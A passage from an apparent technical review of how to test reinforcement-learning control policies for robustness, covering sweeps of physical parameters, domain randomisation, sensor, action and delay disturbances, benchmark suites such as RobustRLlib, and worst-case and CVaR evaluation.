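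Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, tested policies under both constant and changing physics, including a SAC policy trained on varied physics. On the two-legged Walker2d, the SAC policy scored 4,696 with default damping and 4,651 with 2.2 times as much. When the dynamics parameters were rescaled every 200 steps by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, it scored 3,351. The same kind of switching cut its score from 3,909 to 2,044 on the four-legged Ant but had no effect on HalfCheetah. Small changes during an episode can therefore do more damage than a large constant one. However, the constant test changed only damping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Using the same parameter values in both conditions would make the test cleaner.

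Xu and colleagues also disabled one motor after 200 steps and counted only the reward earned afterwards. Those scores cover a shorter period, so they aren't directly comparable to scores from full episodes.

### Changing parameters singly, then jointly

As with architectures, changing one parameter at a time misses how changes combine. On CartPole, halving the push force or doubling the cart's mass roughly halves the effect of a push, and doing both reduces it to about a quarter. Doubling both the force and the mass leaves the effect almost unchanged. A joint sweep therefore includes some settings that are much harder than any single change and others that barely change the task.

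Testing every combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical. Seven values for each of the five CartPole parameters give 16,807 combinations, so testing ten policies for 20 episodes each at every combination would take 3,361,400 episodes.

| Design | Settings | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time | 31 | 6,200 |
| Full grid | 16,807 | 3,361,400 |
| Random draws, one episode per policy in each | 1,000 | 10,000 |
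| All combinations of the lowest and highest values | 32 | 6,400 |

A sixth parameter would make the full grid seven times larger but would not increase the number of random draws needed. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of a policy's success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, however many parameters vary. Only about one random draw in 3,000 falls near a corner, with all five parameters in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges, so the corner settings need a separate test. The three smaller designs together take less than 1% of the episodes in the full grid. Every policy should face the same draws, so that none gets an easier set by luck.

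### Fixed, random and extreme physics

Packer and colleagues combined these choices into a protocol in 2018. Their six tasks were CartPole, HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and the classic problems MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum. Each task has three versions. In the fixed version (D, for deterministic), all parameters keep their default values. In the random version (R), each parameter takes a new value at the start of every episode, drawn uniformly from an interval around the default. In the extreme version (E), each value comes from one of two intervals on either side of the random version's interval.

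For CartPole, the push force is either fixed at 10 or drawn at random from 5 to 15, the pole length is fixed at 0.5 or drawn from 0.25 to 0.75, and the pole mass is fixed at 0.1 or drawn from 0.05 to 0.5. Because the random mass is drawn uniformly, the pole is heavier than the fixed value in 89% of randomized episodes.

| Hopper parameter | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
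| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

In the extreme version, every parameter lies outside its random interval at once. Neither the random nor the extreme version therefore includes a robot with unusually weak motors but ordinary density and friction, although a real robot could easily be like this.

Packer and colleagues trained policies in each version and tested them in all three, which gives nine train-test pairs. They chose the hyperparameters for each training version by success in that version. They trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and tested it for 1,000, and they repeated the whole procedure five times.

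They scored success rather than return. A hopper succeeds if it travels 20 metres, for example, and a pendulum if it stays within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps. This matters in a dynamics sweep because a heavier robot uses more energy, which can lower the return in these tasks even when the robot walks just as far.

If $S_{XY}$ is the success rate after training in version $X$ and testing in version $Y$, the three summary scores are

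$$\text{Default} = S_{DD}, \qquad \text{Interpolation} = S_{RR}, \qquad \text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{S_{DR}\,S_{DE}\,S_{RE}}$$

Interpolation measures performance on new physics settings drawn from the range used in training, while Extrapolation measures performance on settings outside the training conditions. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of several success rates, so rates of 80%, 50% and 20% give a score of 43%, but a single rate of 0% makes the score zero.

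#### PPO on Hopper

PPO with the plain feed-forward network scored 85.5% on Default, 39.7% on Interpolation and 10.4% on Extrapolation. The policies that scored 39.7% had trained on the same range of physics they were tested on, so the drop from Default may not reflect fragility. The range may be harder than the default, but most of the drop probably occurred because PPO didn't learn to handle the range well. When combined with EPOpt, a method that concentrates on the hardest environments, PPO reached 80.8% on the same test.

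The 10.4% also needs careful interpretation because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on default physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Low scores partly reflect that choice. The protocol can be used to compare algorithms, but its percentages don't estimate how often a robot would fail in use.

Extrapolation, the extreme version, can be easier than Interpolation. On MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill within 110 steps, PPO scored 84.1% on Interpolation and 90.2% on Extrapolation. Maps of the return at each parameter setting showed that much of the extreme version combines strong pushes with light cars, which makes the hill easy to climb. Plotting results against the parameters, instead of reporting only an average, reveals such cases.

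### Training on varied physics

Training in the random version is an example of domain randomisation. Instead of maximising the return under one set of dynamics, the algorithm maximises its average over many:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[J(\pi, P_\mu)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a set of physical parameters, such as a mass and a friction coefficient, that the simulator draws from the distribution $\rho$. Researchers hope that the real machine will resemble some of the simulated ones closely enough for the policy to work.

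A policy can do well across the range by adopting a behaviour that works tolerably everywhere. On HalfCheetah, policies from the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides. They ran more slowly but recovered better from stumbles. A policy with memory can also use the results of its actions to estimate the current physics and adjust its behaviour.

Training a policy under varied conditions doesn't guarantee that it will succeed outside the range of those conditions. In *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) doubt that simulators can supply enough variety for complex settings, such as robots interacting with people.

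#### Plain and specialised methods

Packer and colleagues compared ordinary A2C and PPO with two methods designed for varied environments. EPOpt runs 100 episodes with different physics and, after an initial phase, trains only on the 10% with the lowest returns. RL² uses a recurrent network that also receives past actions and rewards, and it keeps its memory over two episodes in the same environment to adapt. The table gives average success over the six tasks. The RL² rows use the recurrent network, and the other rows use the plain one.

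| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

The paper concludes that ordinary algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones, but its table only partly supports this. Three of the four specialised combinations did much worse than plain A2C or PPO, but they also did badly with default physics. They had mostly failed to learn the tasks within the training budget, so their low Extrapolation scores are weak evidence of how they handle unfamiliar physics. The fourth, EPOpt with PPO, beat plain PPO on all three averages.

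The comparison between A2C and PPO is misleading because PPO never solved Pendulum under default physics and scored zero there. A2C leads by 15 points on Extrapolation, but without Pendulum both average about 58%. Excluding Pendulum also shrinks the lead of EPOpt with PPO over plain PPO from 11 points to 2.

#### A newer comparison

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) compares a new method, RAPO, with PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, EPOpt and RARL, which trains the policy against a learned adversary. RAPO samples environments more often if they are hard for the current policy, and also trains against unfavourable outcomes within each episode. On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default, in steps of 0.1, with five training seeds. They treated 0.8 to 1.2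 as the familiar range.

Outside that range, ordinary PPO's performance collapsed. Domain randomisation slowed the decline but did not stop it. RARL was unstable, EPOpt was more cautious but earned a lower return, and RAPO's performance fell the least. The sweeps varied mass and inertia separately, so neither represents a robot built from denser material. Changing inertia at constant mass corresponds to moving material towards or away from a body's centre.

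Kim and Sreenath also tested a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. In the unfamiliar condition, the load and the cable length were each twice their largest values in the familiar condition, and the random forces on the drone were twice as strong. The error is the load's distance from its intended path.

| Method | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | Crashes, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
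| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Randomisation reduced PPO's crashes from 40% to 12% with almost no loss of performance under familiar conditions. EPOpt and RARL did not clearly improve on randomisation, which fits the 2018 finding that simple variation in training is hard to beat. RAPO did clearly better, though the evidence comes from its own developers. Chen and colleagues' broader benchmark also found an advantage for algorithms built for robustness, so the 2018 finding doesn't necessarily hold for every specialised method.

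The errors in the table cover only flights that did not crash, so PPO's 18.2 cm leaves out its worst flights and understates the gap between the methods. The load, the cable and the disturbances all changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the crashes.

### Sweeps that cannot separate policies

A sweep is uninformative if nearly every policy passes it. Plain A2C and PPO both scored 100% on Interpolation for CartPole, so that test can't rank them. A wider range would fix this ceiling effect. The same problem can affect only part of a sweep. In Kim and Sreenath's Walker2d experiments, raising friction above the default changed nothing, apparently because the feet already gripped well enough. A flat curve over that half of the friction sweep is therefore no evidence of robustness.

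The width of a parameter range is a poor guide to its severity, and mild ranges are harder to spot when returns have no fixed maximum. Xu and colleagues varied Walker2d's damping from 0.3 to 2.2 times the default, and most policies' scores moved by about 1%. The policies differed by as much as they had under default physics, so the sweep mostly repeated the nominal ranking. Doubling Hopper's mass, however, cut the score of the SAC policy trained on varied physics from 3,011 to 809, and the score of Xu and colleagues' own method from 3,434 to 1,349.

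The opposite problem is a floor effect, in which every policy fails. In *GEM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scaled the body masses of simulated robots without retraining the policies. On AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way to a goal, every method scored near zero across the sweep. *GEM* attributes this to the combination of the perturbation and the scoring, and doesn't count it as a failure of the algorithms. In the main benchmark, the GEM method had averaged 66.3 on AntMaze. If the near-zero scores include the setting with normal mass, the test procedure must be at fault, because nothing had changed for the robot. Testers should therefore include the nominal setting in every sweep and check that it reproduces the known score before they interpret the other results.

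A policy can also have a success rate near zero before the sweep begins, as some did in the rounding and weight-noise tests. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers for a simulated human body with 416 muscles while randomly varying muscle strength by up to 20%. A controller that imitates recorded human motion never managed the stairs, even at normal strength. Over all 22 tasks, PPO's average success fell from 3.4% in the training environment to 2.9% across the strength sweep, while that of a stronger algorithm, DynSyn-SAC, fell from 52.0% to 34.8%. PPO's drop was smaller only because it had succeeded on just one task in the training environment.

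A short pilot can prevent most of these problems. The tester runs a few policies at the nominal setting, at the ends of each range and at some points in between, then adjusts each range until scores run from near the nominal score to near failure. The pilot should use policies that won't appear in the final comparison, so that nobody can tune the ranges to favour one of them.

### Does simulated robustness carry over to hardware?

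Testers often run dynamics sweeps because they can't run many trials on a real machine. The sweep is then useful only if policies that do better in perturbed simulations also tend to do better on the machine. In the puck-pushing study, an early example of testing both ways, Peng and colleagues trained four kinds of policy and tested each over 100 simulated episodes with random physics, then on the real arm. They randomised 95 parameters when training three of the four.

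| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, varied physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Plain with the last 8 states and actions, varied physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Plain, varied physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Plain, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The two rankings match exactly, which would happen by chance only once in 24 times if the four policies were ordered at random. But there were too few robot trials to establish the whole order, since the recurrent policy's lead of 19 points over the next one is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The trials do establish that the policy trained on fixed physics, which also ranked last in simulation, was by far the worst.

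The simulation was less accurate about the size of the differences. The fixed-physics policy succeeded in 51% of simulated trials but failed all ten on the real robot, which suggests that its true success rate on the robot is probably below 26%. This may be because some of the random simulations have physics close to the default, where this policy works, while the real arm differs from the default in the same way on every trial. Peng and colleagues had calibrated the simulator only roughly, and when they sent identical commands to the real and simulated arms, the joints moved quite differently.

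They also trained recurrent policies with one parameter held fixed and tested them on the robot. Success fell from 89% to 64% when the arm's masses didn't vary in training, to 48% when the puck's friction didn't vary, and to below 30% when either timing variation or sensor noise was left out. A sweep of only masses and friction would therefore have missed two of the differences that mattered most on this robot.

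Another test changed the physics of the real system by attaching a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction with the table. The recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of trials, which is good evidence that it tolerates this particular change. The packet is also an example of a cheap way to perturb real hardware.

A stronger test of agreement would use more policies, chosen to score equally well under default physics but differently in the sweep. Otherwise the score under default physics might predict the hardware ranking just as well as the sweep does. Peng and colleagues report simulated success only under random physics, so their results can't be used to check this. Each policy would also need the same number of robot trials, enough to distinguish a success rate of 70% from one of 90%.

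## Disturbing sensors, actions and timing

Even when a simulator matches a machine's physics exactly, a policy can fail on the machine because the sensors misread the state, the motors don't do what the policy commands, or the commands arrive late. On the puck-pushing robot, leaving sensor noise or timing variation out of training hurt performance more than holding the masses or the friction constant. A tester can add such faults to almost any simulator with a few lines of code between the policy and the environment.

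### Three formulas

The simplest observation disturbance adds an error $\varepsilon_t$ to the true state before the policy receives it:

$$\tilde o_t = s_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o_t)$$

The error can be fresh noise at every step, a constant offset or a brief spike. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) also simulates stuck sensors, which repeat their last reading for a while, and dropped sensors, which send zero. On CartPole, a dropped angle sensor would give the policy a plausible but false reading of a perfectly upright pole.

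An action disturbance changes the command on its way to the motor:

$$\tilde a_t = \mathrm{clip}(a_t) + \eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the error, and clipping limits the command to the motor's range. The result can depend on whether the error is added before or after clipping. If the limit is 1, the command is 1.3 and the error is −0.2, adding the error after clipping gives 0.8, but adding it before clipping gives 1, as if there were no error. Chen and colleagues use both orders in different tests, so testers have to report which one they used. CartPole's only actions are two fixed pushes, so a tester can't add an error to them and instead replaces some with random ones.

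Latency delays a signal by $\delta$ steps, either on its way to the motor or on its way from the sensor:

$$\tilde a_t = a_{t-\delta} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde o_t = s_{t-\delta}$$

For a policy without memory, a sensor delay of $\delta$ steps has the same effect as an equal motor delay after the first few steps, because in both cases the machine executes the policy's response to $s_{t-\delta}$. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found similar performance under both. The delays add up, so three steps in the sensor and three in the motor give a total delay of six steps.

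Real delays are rarely a whole number of steps. Chen and colleagues interpolate between time-stamped observations, which lets them test a delay of 4 milliseconds on a robot that acts every 8 milliseconds. The tester also has to decide what happens before the first delayed signal arrives. Chen and colleagues hold the first command and the first observation until it does.

A slow processor can also reduce throughput, so the policy makes a new decision only every $k$ steps and repeats its last action in between. This fault is different from latency and needs its own test.

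#### How these differ from a change in physics

With a heavier pole, the four CartPole numbers still describe the full state, so a policy with the same inputs can learn the right push for every situation. Independent random errors in the actions leave this true as well. If $q(\tilde a \mid a)$ is the probability that the motor executes $\tilde a$ when the policy commands $a$, the policy faces the dynamics

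$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} q(\tilde a \mid a)\,P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)$$

Action noise of this kind therefore amounts to a change in the dynamics. Sensor noise is different because the same reading can come from different states, which a policy without memory has to treat alike. A delay hides the commands that have been sent but not yet carried out. These commands also affect what happens next, so the full state becomes $(s_t, a_{t-1}, \dots, a_{t-\delta})$. If a policy without memory does badly even after retraining under noise or delay, it may lack the information it needs.

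### Writing the disturbance down

The seven-field format of Chen and colleagues makes these choices explicit. The table fills it in for three CartPole tests.

| Field | Sensor error | Action error | Late commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Observation | Action | Latency |
| Factor | Pole angle | Direction of the push | Delay of the push |
| Mode | Random offset | Random replacement | Fixed buffer |
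| Size | Uniform from −1 to 1 degree | 10% of pushes | 2 steps |
| Resampling rule | Once per episode | Every step | Never |
| Schedule | Whole episode | From step 100 onwards | Whole episode |
| Seed | 11 | 12 | Not needed |

Giving each disturbance its own seed keeps its random draws the same when the tester adds another one.

The size of the noise needs care because observations have different units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on all four CartPole observations shifts the angle by about 5.7 degrees, nearly half the 12-degree limit, but the cart's position by only 4% of its limit. Chen and colleagues offer a version that scales the noise to each observation's usual spread, $\sigma_i = c\,\hat\sigma_i$.

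### A controller that survives each change but not both

A one-line controller shows what goes wrong when a tester applies disturbances only one at a time. Let $x(t)$ be a machine's distance from its target. Left alone, the distance grows by 20% per step, and the controller pushes back in proportion to it:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + b\,u(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.9\,x(t)$$

The motor's strength is $b$, nominally 1. Substituting the controller gives $x(t+1) = (1.2 - 0.9b)\,x(t)$. At $b=1$ the factor is 0.3, so the machine closes 70% of the remaining distance to the target at every step. It settles on the target if the factor is between −1 and 1, which requires $b$ to be between 0.222 and 2.444. Doubling $b$ makes the factor −0.6, so the machine overshoots at every step but still settles.

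Now let each command arrive one step late:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) - 0.9b\,x(t-1)$$

Trying a solution of the form $x(t) = z^t$ gives

$$z^2 - 1.2z + 0.9b = 0$$

The machine settles if both roots of this equation have a modulus (size) below 1. For $b$ above 0.4 the roots are a complex pair whose product is $0.9b$, so each has modulus $\sqrt{0.9b}$. The upper limit for $b$ therefore falls from 2.444 to $1/0.9 = 1.111$, while the lower limit stays at 0.222.

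The table gives the size of the factor or root for this controller and for one with a gain of 1.0 instead of 0.9. The machine settles only if this size is below 1.

| Motor strength $b$ | Delay | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | None | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 1 | One step | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| 2 | One step | 1.342 | 1.414 |

The original controller remains stable with either a doubled motor or the delay, but diverges with both. If the machine starts at a distance of 1 from the target with no command waiting, after nine steps it is 0.01 away with the doubled motor, 0.43 with the delay, and 15.7 with both.

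The last column shows the effect of rounding the gain from 0.9 to 1.0, as an engineer might do to save memory. The nominal test result improves, because the factor falls from 0.3 to 0.2. With the delay, however, the modulus is exactly 1, so the machine swings around its target forever with an amplitude of 1.25. A tester who compared the two controllers only without delay would therefore choose the one with the rounded gain.

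Single-factor tests miss these failures because they vary $b$ at zero delay and vary the delay at $b=1$. Neither sweep combines a doubled motor with a delay, so passing both does not show that the policy can handle that combination. The safe range for $b$ applies only to the delay at which it was measured.

Combined changes can also do less harm than either change alone. Halving the motor's strength without a delay slows the controller, with a factor of 0.75. With the delay, the halved motor gives a modulus of 0.671, better than either change alone, because the weaker push overshoots less when it arrives late. Adding up the damage from separate tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate the combined damage.

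#### Noise, repetition and memory

The same controller shows why a specification needs a resampling rule. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high at every step, the machine settles 0.129 away from its target. If the error is instead noise redrawn at every step with a standard deviation of 0.1, the machine stays centred on the target and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.094. Adding the one-step delay leaves the effect of the constant error unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the fluctuation to 0.266.

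Low throughput does less harm here than latency. If the controller decides only every second step and repeats its command in between, the distance is multiplied by −0.54 every two steps, which is a factor of about 0.735 per step in magnitude. With the delay, the factor is 0.949, even though in both cases no command is based on a reading more than one step old.

Memory can help with the delay. A controller that remembers its last command can predict where the machine will be when the next one arrives, and push according to that prediction:

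$$u(t) = -0.9\,\bigl(1.2\,x(t) + u(t-1)\bigr)$$

The prediction assumes that $b=1$. When this holds, the prediction is exact, and after the first step the machine again closes 70% of the distance per step, as if there were no delay. With a doubled motor the modulus is 1.039, so even this controller diverges, though much more slowly than the one without memory. Its upper limit for $b$ is 1.926, compared with 1.111 without memory.

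### Combined disturbances on trained policies

Neural policies seldom allow such calculations, but experiments have found that some combinations of changes harm performance less than the individual changes do, while others seem to harm it much more. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested six training methods on a cart-pole while varying the pole's length and mass together. For five of them, scaling both parameters in the same direction gave a smaller error than scaling just one.

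Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined many mild disturbances. They delayed observations and actions by three steps each and rewards by ten, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to observations and actions. Readings occasionally stuck or dropped out for a step, and the physics varied slightly. They also added ten meaningless numbers to each observation. The algorithms had come close to their best return with any one of these disturbances alone. The table gives the average return of D4PG, an extension of DDPG, over five seeds.

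| Task | None | All, mild | All, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | 860 | 482 | 175 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 |

Even the mild combination reduced the four-legged robot's return by 21% and the humanoid's by 89%. The agents trained under the disturbances with hyperparameters tuned for undisturbed tasks, so these losses show that the combination is hard to learn. A frozen policy might lose more or less. The two three-step delays also add up to a six-step delay, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues class as medium when it affects only one signal. Part of the drop may therefore come from this longer delay rather than from any interaction between different kinds of disturbance.

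Testers can rarely try every combination of disturbances, but they can often try every pair. Six disturbances make 15 pairs, and running ten policies for 20 episodes on each pair takes 3,000 episodes. Three disturbances could still cause a failure that no pair does, so the tester should add the larger combinations that are likely on the real machine. An overloaded processor, for example, may delay both the camera images and the motor commands.

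### Published rankings disagree

In their main experiments, Glossop and colleagues compared the effects of disturbing a cart-pole's observations, its actions (the force on the cart) and its dynamics (by tapping the top of the pole). They trained policies without disturbances using PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP (a version of RARL with several adversaries), then ran each frozen policy for 25 episodes per setting. They concluded that policies tolerate disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. PPO, for example, kept nearly its full return with a constant force of up to 5 newtons added to its actions.

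However, the ranking depended on how the disturbance changed over time. A false reading that lasted two steps had hardly any effect, even when it was very large, but a sawtooth or triangle wave in the observations quickly drove the return towards zero. The policy can recover from a brief error because it then receives the true state again, whereas a wave keeps distorting its observations. A test that used only brief errors would have made disturbed observations seem the least harmful of the three.

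In *OmniPiano* (November 2026), where PPO controlled piano-playing hands, disturbing the actions or the hands' starting pose hurt performance most, while changes to gravity and friction generally mattered less. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found changes in physics most damaging on both tasks where they compared the parts of a combined disturbance.

These results don't contradict each other, because nobody has put the disturbances on a common scale. A force in newtons, an angle in radians and a percentage change in gravity are not comparable, and widening the range of any one of them can move it to the top of the ranking. A ranking becomes useful if the size of each disturbance reflects what the real machine is likely to encounter. For one robot, Chen and colleagues took the delay (83 milliseconds) and the command error (0.020 radians) from hardware logs and used these values as the second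 of four test levels.

Glossop and colleagues also tried training with noise. PPO and RAP almost always did best after training without it, even when the test was noisy, and their return fell to nearly zero when they trained with noisy observations. Training PPO for up to twice as long with noise on the pole did not help. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' agents, however, learned well with mild observation noise. Still, a policy trained under the disturbance can be a poor reference, because the disturbance can impair its training.

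### The RobustRLlib results

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, is one of the broadest tests of robust training methods so far. Its main comparison covers 20 algorithms, 14 designed for robustness and six standard. Half of its 220 test configurations are for algorithms that learn by acting in the environment (online) and half are for those that learn from stored data (offline). Each algorithm's five frozen policies run 20 paired episodes per configuration, in which every policy faces the same random draws.

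The configurations have four levels of severity. On the walking robots, gravity, body shape or motor strength changes by 10% at the first level and 40% at the fourth. The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the first level and 5.1 at the fourth, on a scale where 100 is a good reference score for each task.

This comparison provides almost no evidence about robustness to sensor or timing changes, because none of its 220 configurations disturbs the observations or adds a delay. Of these, 212 change the physics and the other eight alter the actions in a maze.

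The 10.3 points also overstate what the robustness techniques contribute, because some robust methods build on better standard algorithms than others. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with its own base algorithm where they could. In these comparisons, the two families of online methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points on average, and the three offline families gained 3.8, 2.5 and −0.1. The family that gained 2.5 uses generative models to generate future states. It scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm, but most of that lead came from its strong base algorithm. The 95% interval for its 2.5-point gain runs from −0.3 to 4.9.

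Training conditions also make the results harder to interpret. ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations, had about 5 million training steps, while plain PPO had 2 million. On the walking robots, SAC with domain randomisation trained on changes of up to 10%, so the mildest test level lay at the edge of its training range.

#### Strengths outside the intended target

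A second set of tests covers sensors and timing. Chen and colleagues applied 22 disturbances to Hopper, testing online and offline algorithms separately. The disturbances included sensor noise, motor errors, pushes, changing motor strength and delays of up to 16 milliseconds.

Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomisation did best under changed physics, which it was designed to handle, and also under delayed execution, for which it had no special training. A version of ATLA with memory did best with disturbed observations, its intended target, and also with disturbed actions. Among the offline methods, the best one depended on the type of disturbance. A method's intended target therefore only partly predicts which disturbances it withstands. These results come from a single robot, so they don't show which method would do best on another task.

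#### Combined disturbances

Chen and colleagues then combined disturbances on Hopper and on Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. They tested the two algorithms they considered strongest, ATLA with memory and an offline method called RORL. Both algorithms fell below half their nominal scores on both tasks, and the combined disturbances lowered scores more than any of the disturbances did alone.

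On Hopper, this is weak evidence that disturbances interact. A delay of one or two steps alone cut the score by about two thirds, and the changes in physics alone cut it even more, so the combined score would have been below half even without an interaction. On Pusher, the masses of the arm's parts varied from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values, a range few real arms would experience. Peng and colleagues, whose study inspired the test, had used a quarter to four times. A combined test would be more informative if each disturbance alone left most of the score intact, as in the motor example.

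#### A robot that works from camera images

The battery-inserting robot kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 0.33 under image blur. Brightening the images changed them about seven times as much as blurring did, yet barely reduced performance. How much an input changes is therefore a poor measure of how severe a test is. Blur probably removes edges and fine detail that the robot needs to locate the battery, whereas brightening leaves them visible.

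These figures from Chen and colleagues measure how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration. They are not success rates, so a value of 0.33 doesn't mean the robot inserted a third of the batteries. The results also come from one model on one task.

#### High scores that hid violations

In another test, a simulated Franka arm had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres under 14 conditions outside the training ranges. Chen and colleagues also recorded a cost whenever the arm strained against its joint limits, with a budget of 20 per episode. They used three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

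PPO with domain randomisation succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, the same rate as SPiDR-PPO, a method that also learns to limit the cost. But SPiDR-PPO stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes and PPO with domain randomisation never did, a difference that success rates alone would not have shown.

The disturbances may not have caused these violations. Domain randomisation has no term for the joint limits, so the policy was not trained to stay within them, even under nominal conditions. To tell whether a disturbance makes a policy less safe, a tester also needs to record the policy's violations without the disturbance.

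Similarly, the two highest-scoring policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

### What each benchmark suite can vary

Several public suites provide ready-made disturbances of this kind. The Real-World RL suite, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, has the widest choice of sensor faults and includes the combined presets described above. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is narrower and is designed for finding the worst case within a stated range of physical parameters. *Robust Gymnasium* has more than 60 tasks and lets the tester choose how often a disturbance occurs and whether it also acts during training. *OmniPiano* applies its disturbances to piano pieces played by one to five simulated hands.

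| Suite | Signals | Timing | Physics and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Noisy, stuck or dropped observations and actions | Late observations, actions and rewards; repeated actions | Lengths, masses, damping and friction, which can drift between episodes |
| RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues | None | None | Physical parameters and outside forces |
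| *Robust Gymnasium* | Observations, actions and rewards | No delays | The robot's body, gravity, wind and the layout of the workspace |
| RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues | Observations, actions, rewards and costs | Late observations, actions and rewards; varying control rate | Physical parameters, pushes, appearance and the position of goals |
| *OmniPiano* | Observations, actions and rewards | No delays | Gravity, friction and the hands' starting pose |

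The Real-World RL suite and RobustRLlib best suit tests for a machine with slow sensors or a slow processor, because the other three suites have no delays. RobustRLlib also covers camera images. Testers who use one of the other suites can add a delay by buffering the last few commands and releasing them late.

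## Searching for the worst case

Most of the tests described so far produce an average, which can hide a single condition that breaks the policy. If such a failure would be serious, a tester should look for it deliberately. This requires defining which conditions to consider and choosing a method to search through them.

### Worst case, average and the mean of the worst fraction

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ is the stated collection of possible dynamics over which a policy is supposed to work, such as CartPole with any constant push force from 6 to 14. The policy's worst-case return is its lowest expected return in the set. The robust objective is to make that as high as possible:

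$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P)$$

Domain randomisation instead maximises the average over a distribution of dynamics. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of conditions:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi,P) \mid J(\pi,P) \le q_\alpha\right]$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and a very small $\alpha$ approaches the worst case. EPOpt, which trains on the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns, roughly maximises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$.

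The table gives made-up returns for three CartPole policies at five equally likely push forces. With $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR is the mean of the two lowest returns.

| Policy | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | Average | CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 420 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 404 | 260 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 220 | 500 | 500 | 480 | 380 | 210 | 200 |
| C | 340 | 360 | 380 | 380 | 360 | 364 | 350 | 340 |

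Policy A has the best average, and policy C has the best worst case. B has a better worst case than A but a worse CVaR, because A does badly at only one force. Someone who tested only at the nominal force of 10 would reject C, even though it is the only policy that never falls below 300.

The worst case depends only on which conditions are in the set, while the average and CVaR also depend on how likely each condition is. The worst-case return is still an average over starting positions, so a policy with a worst case of 490 may drop the pole in some episodes.

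### Four ways to search

A search runs the policy under some of the conditions in the set and reports the lowest return. The untested conditions may be worse, so the result is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. A return of 100 is evidence of a failure, but if the lowest return found is 480, the policy may still fail under a condition that the search didn't test.

This reasoning applies to expected returns, but a tester has only estimates. If 100 conditions all have an expected return of 400 and each estimate has a standard error of 20, the lowest estimate will be around 350 by chance. The tester should therefore rerun the worst condition with fresh episodes and report the new estimate.

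**Grid.** For one or two parameters, a grid is cheap and easy to plot, but it can miss a failure between its points.

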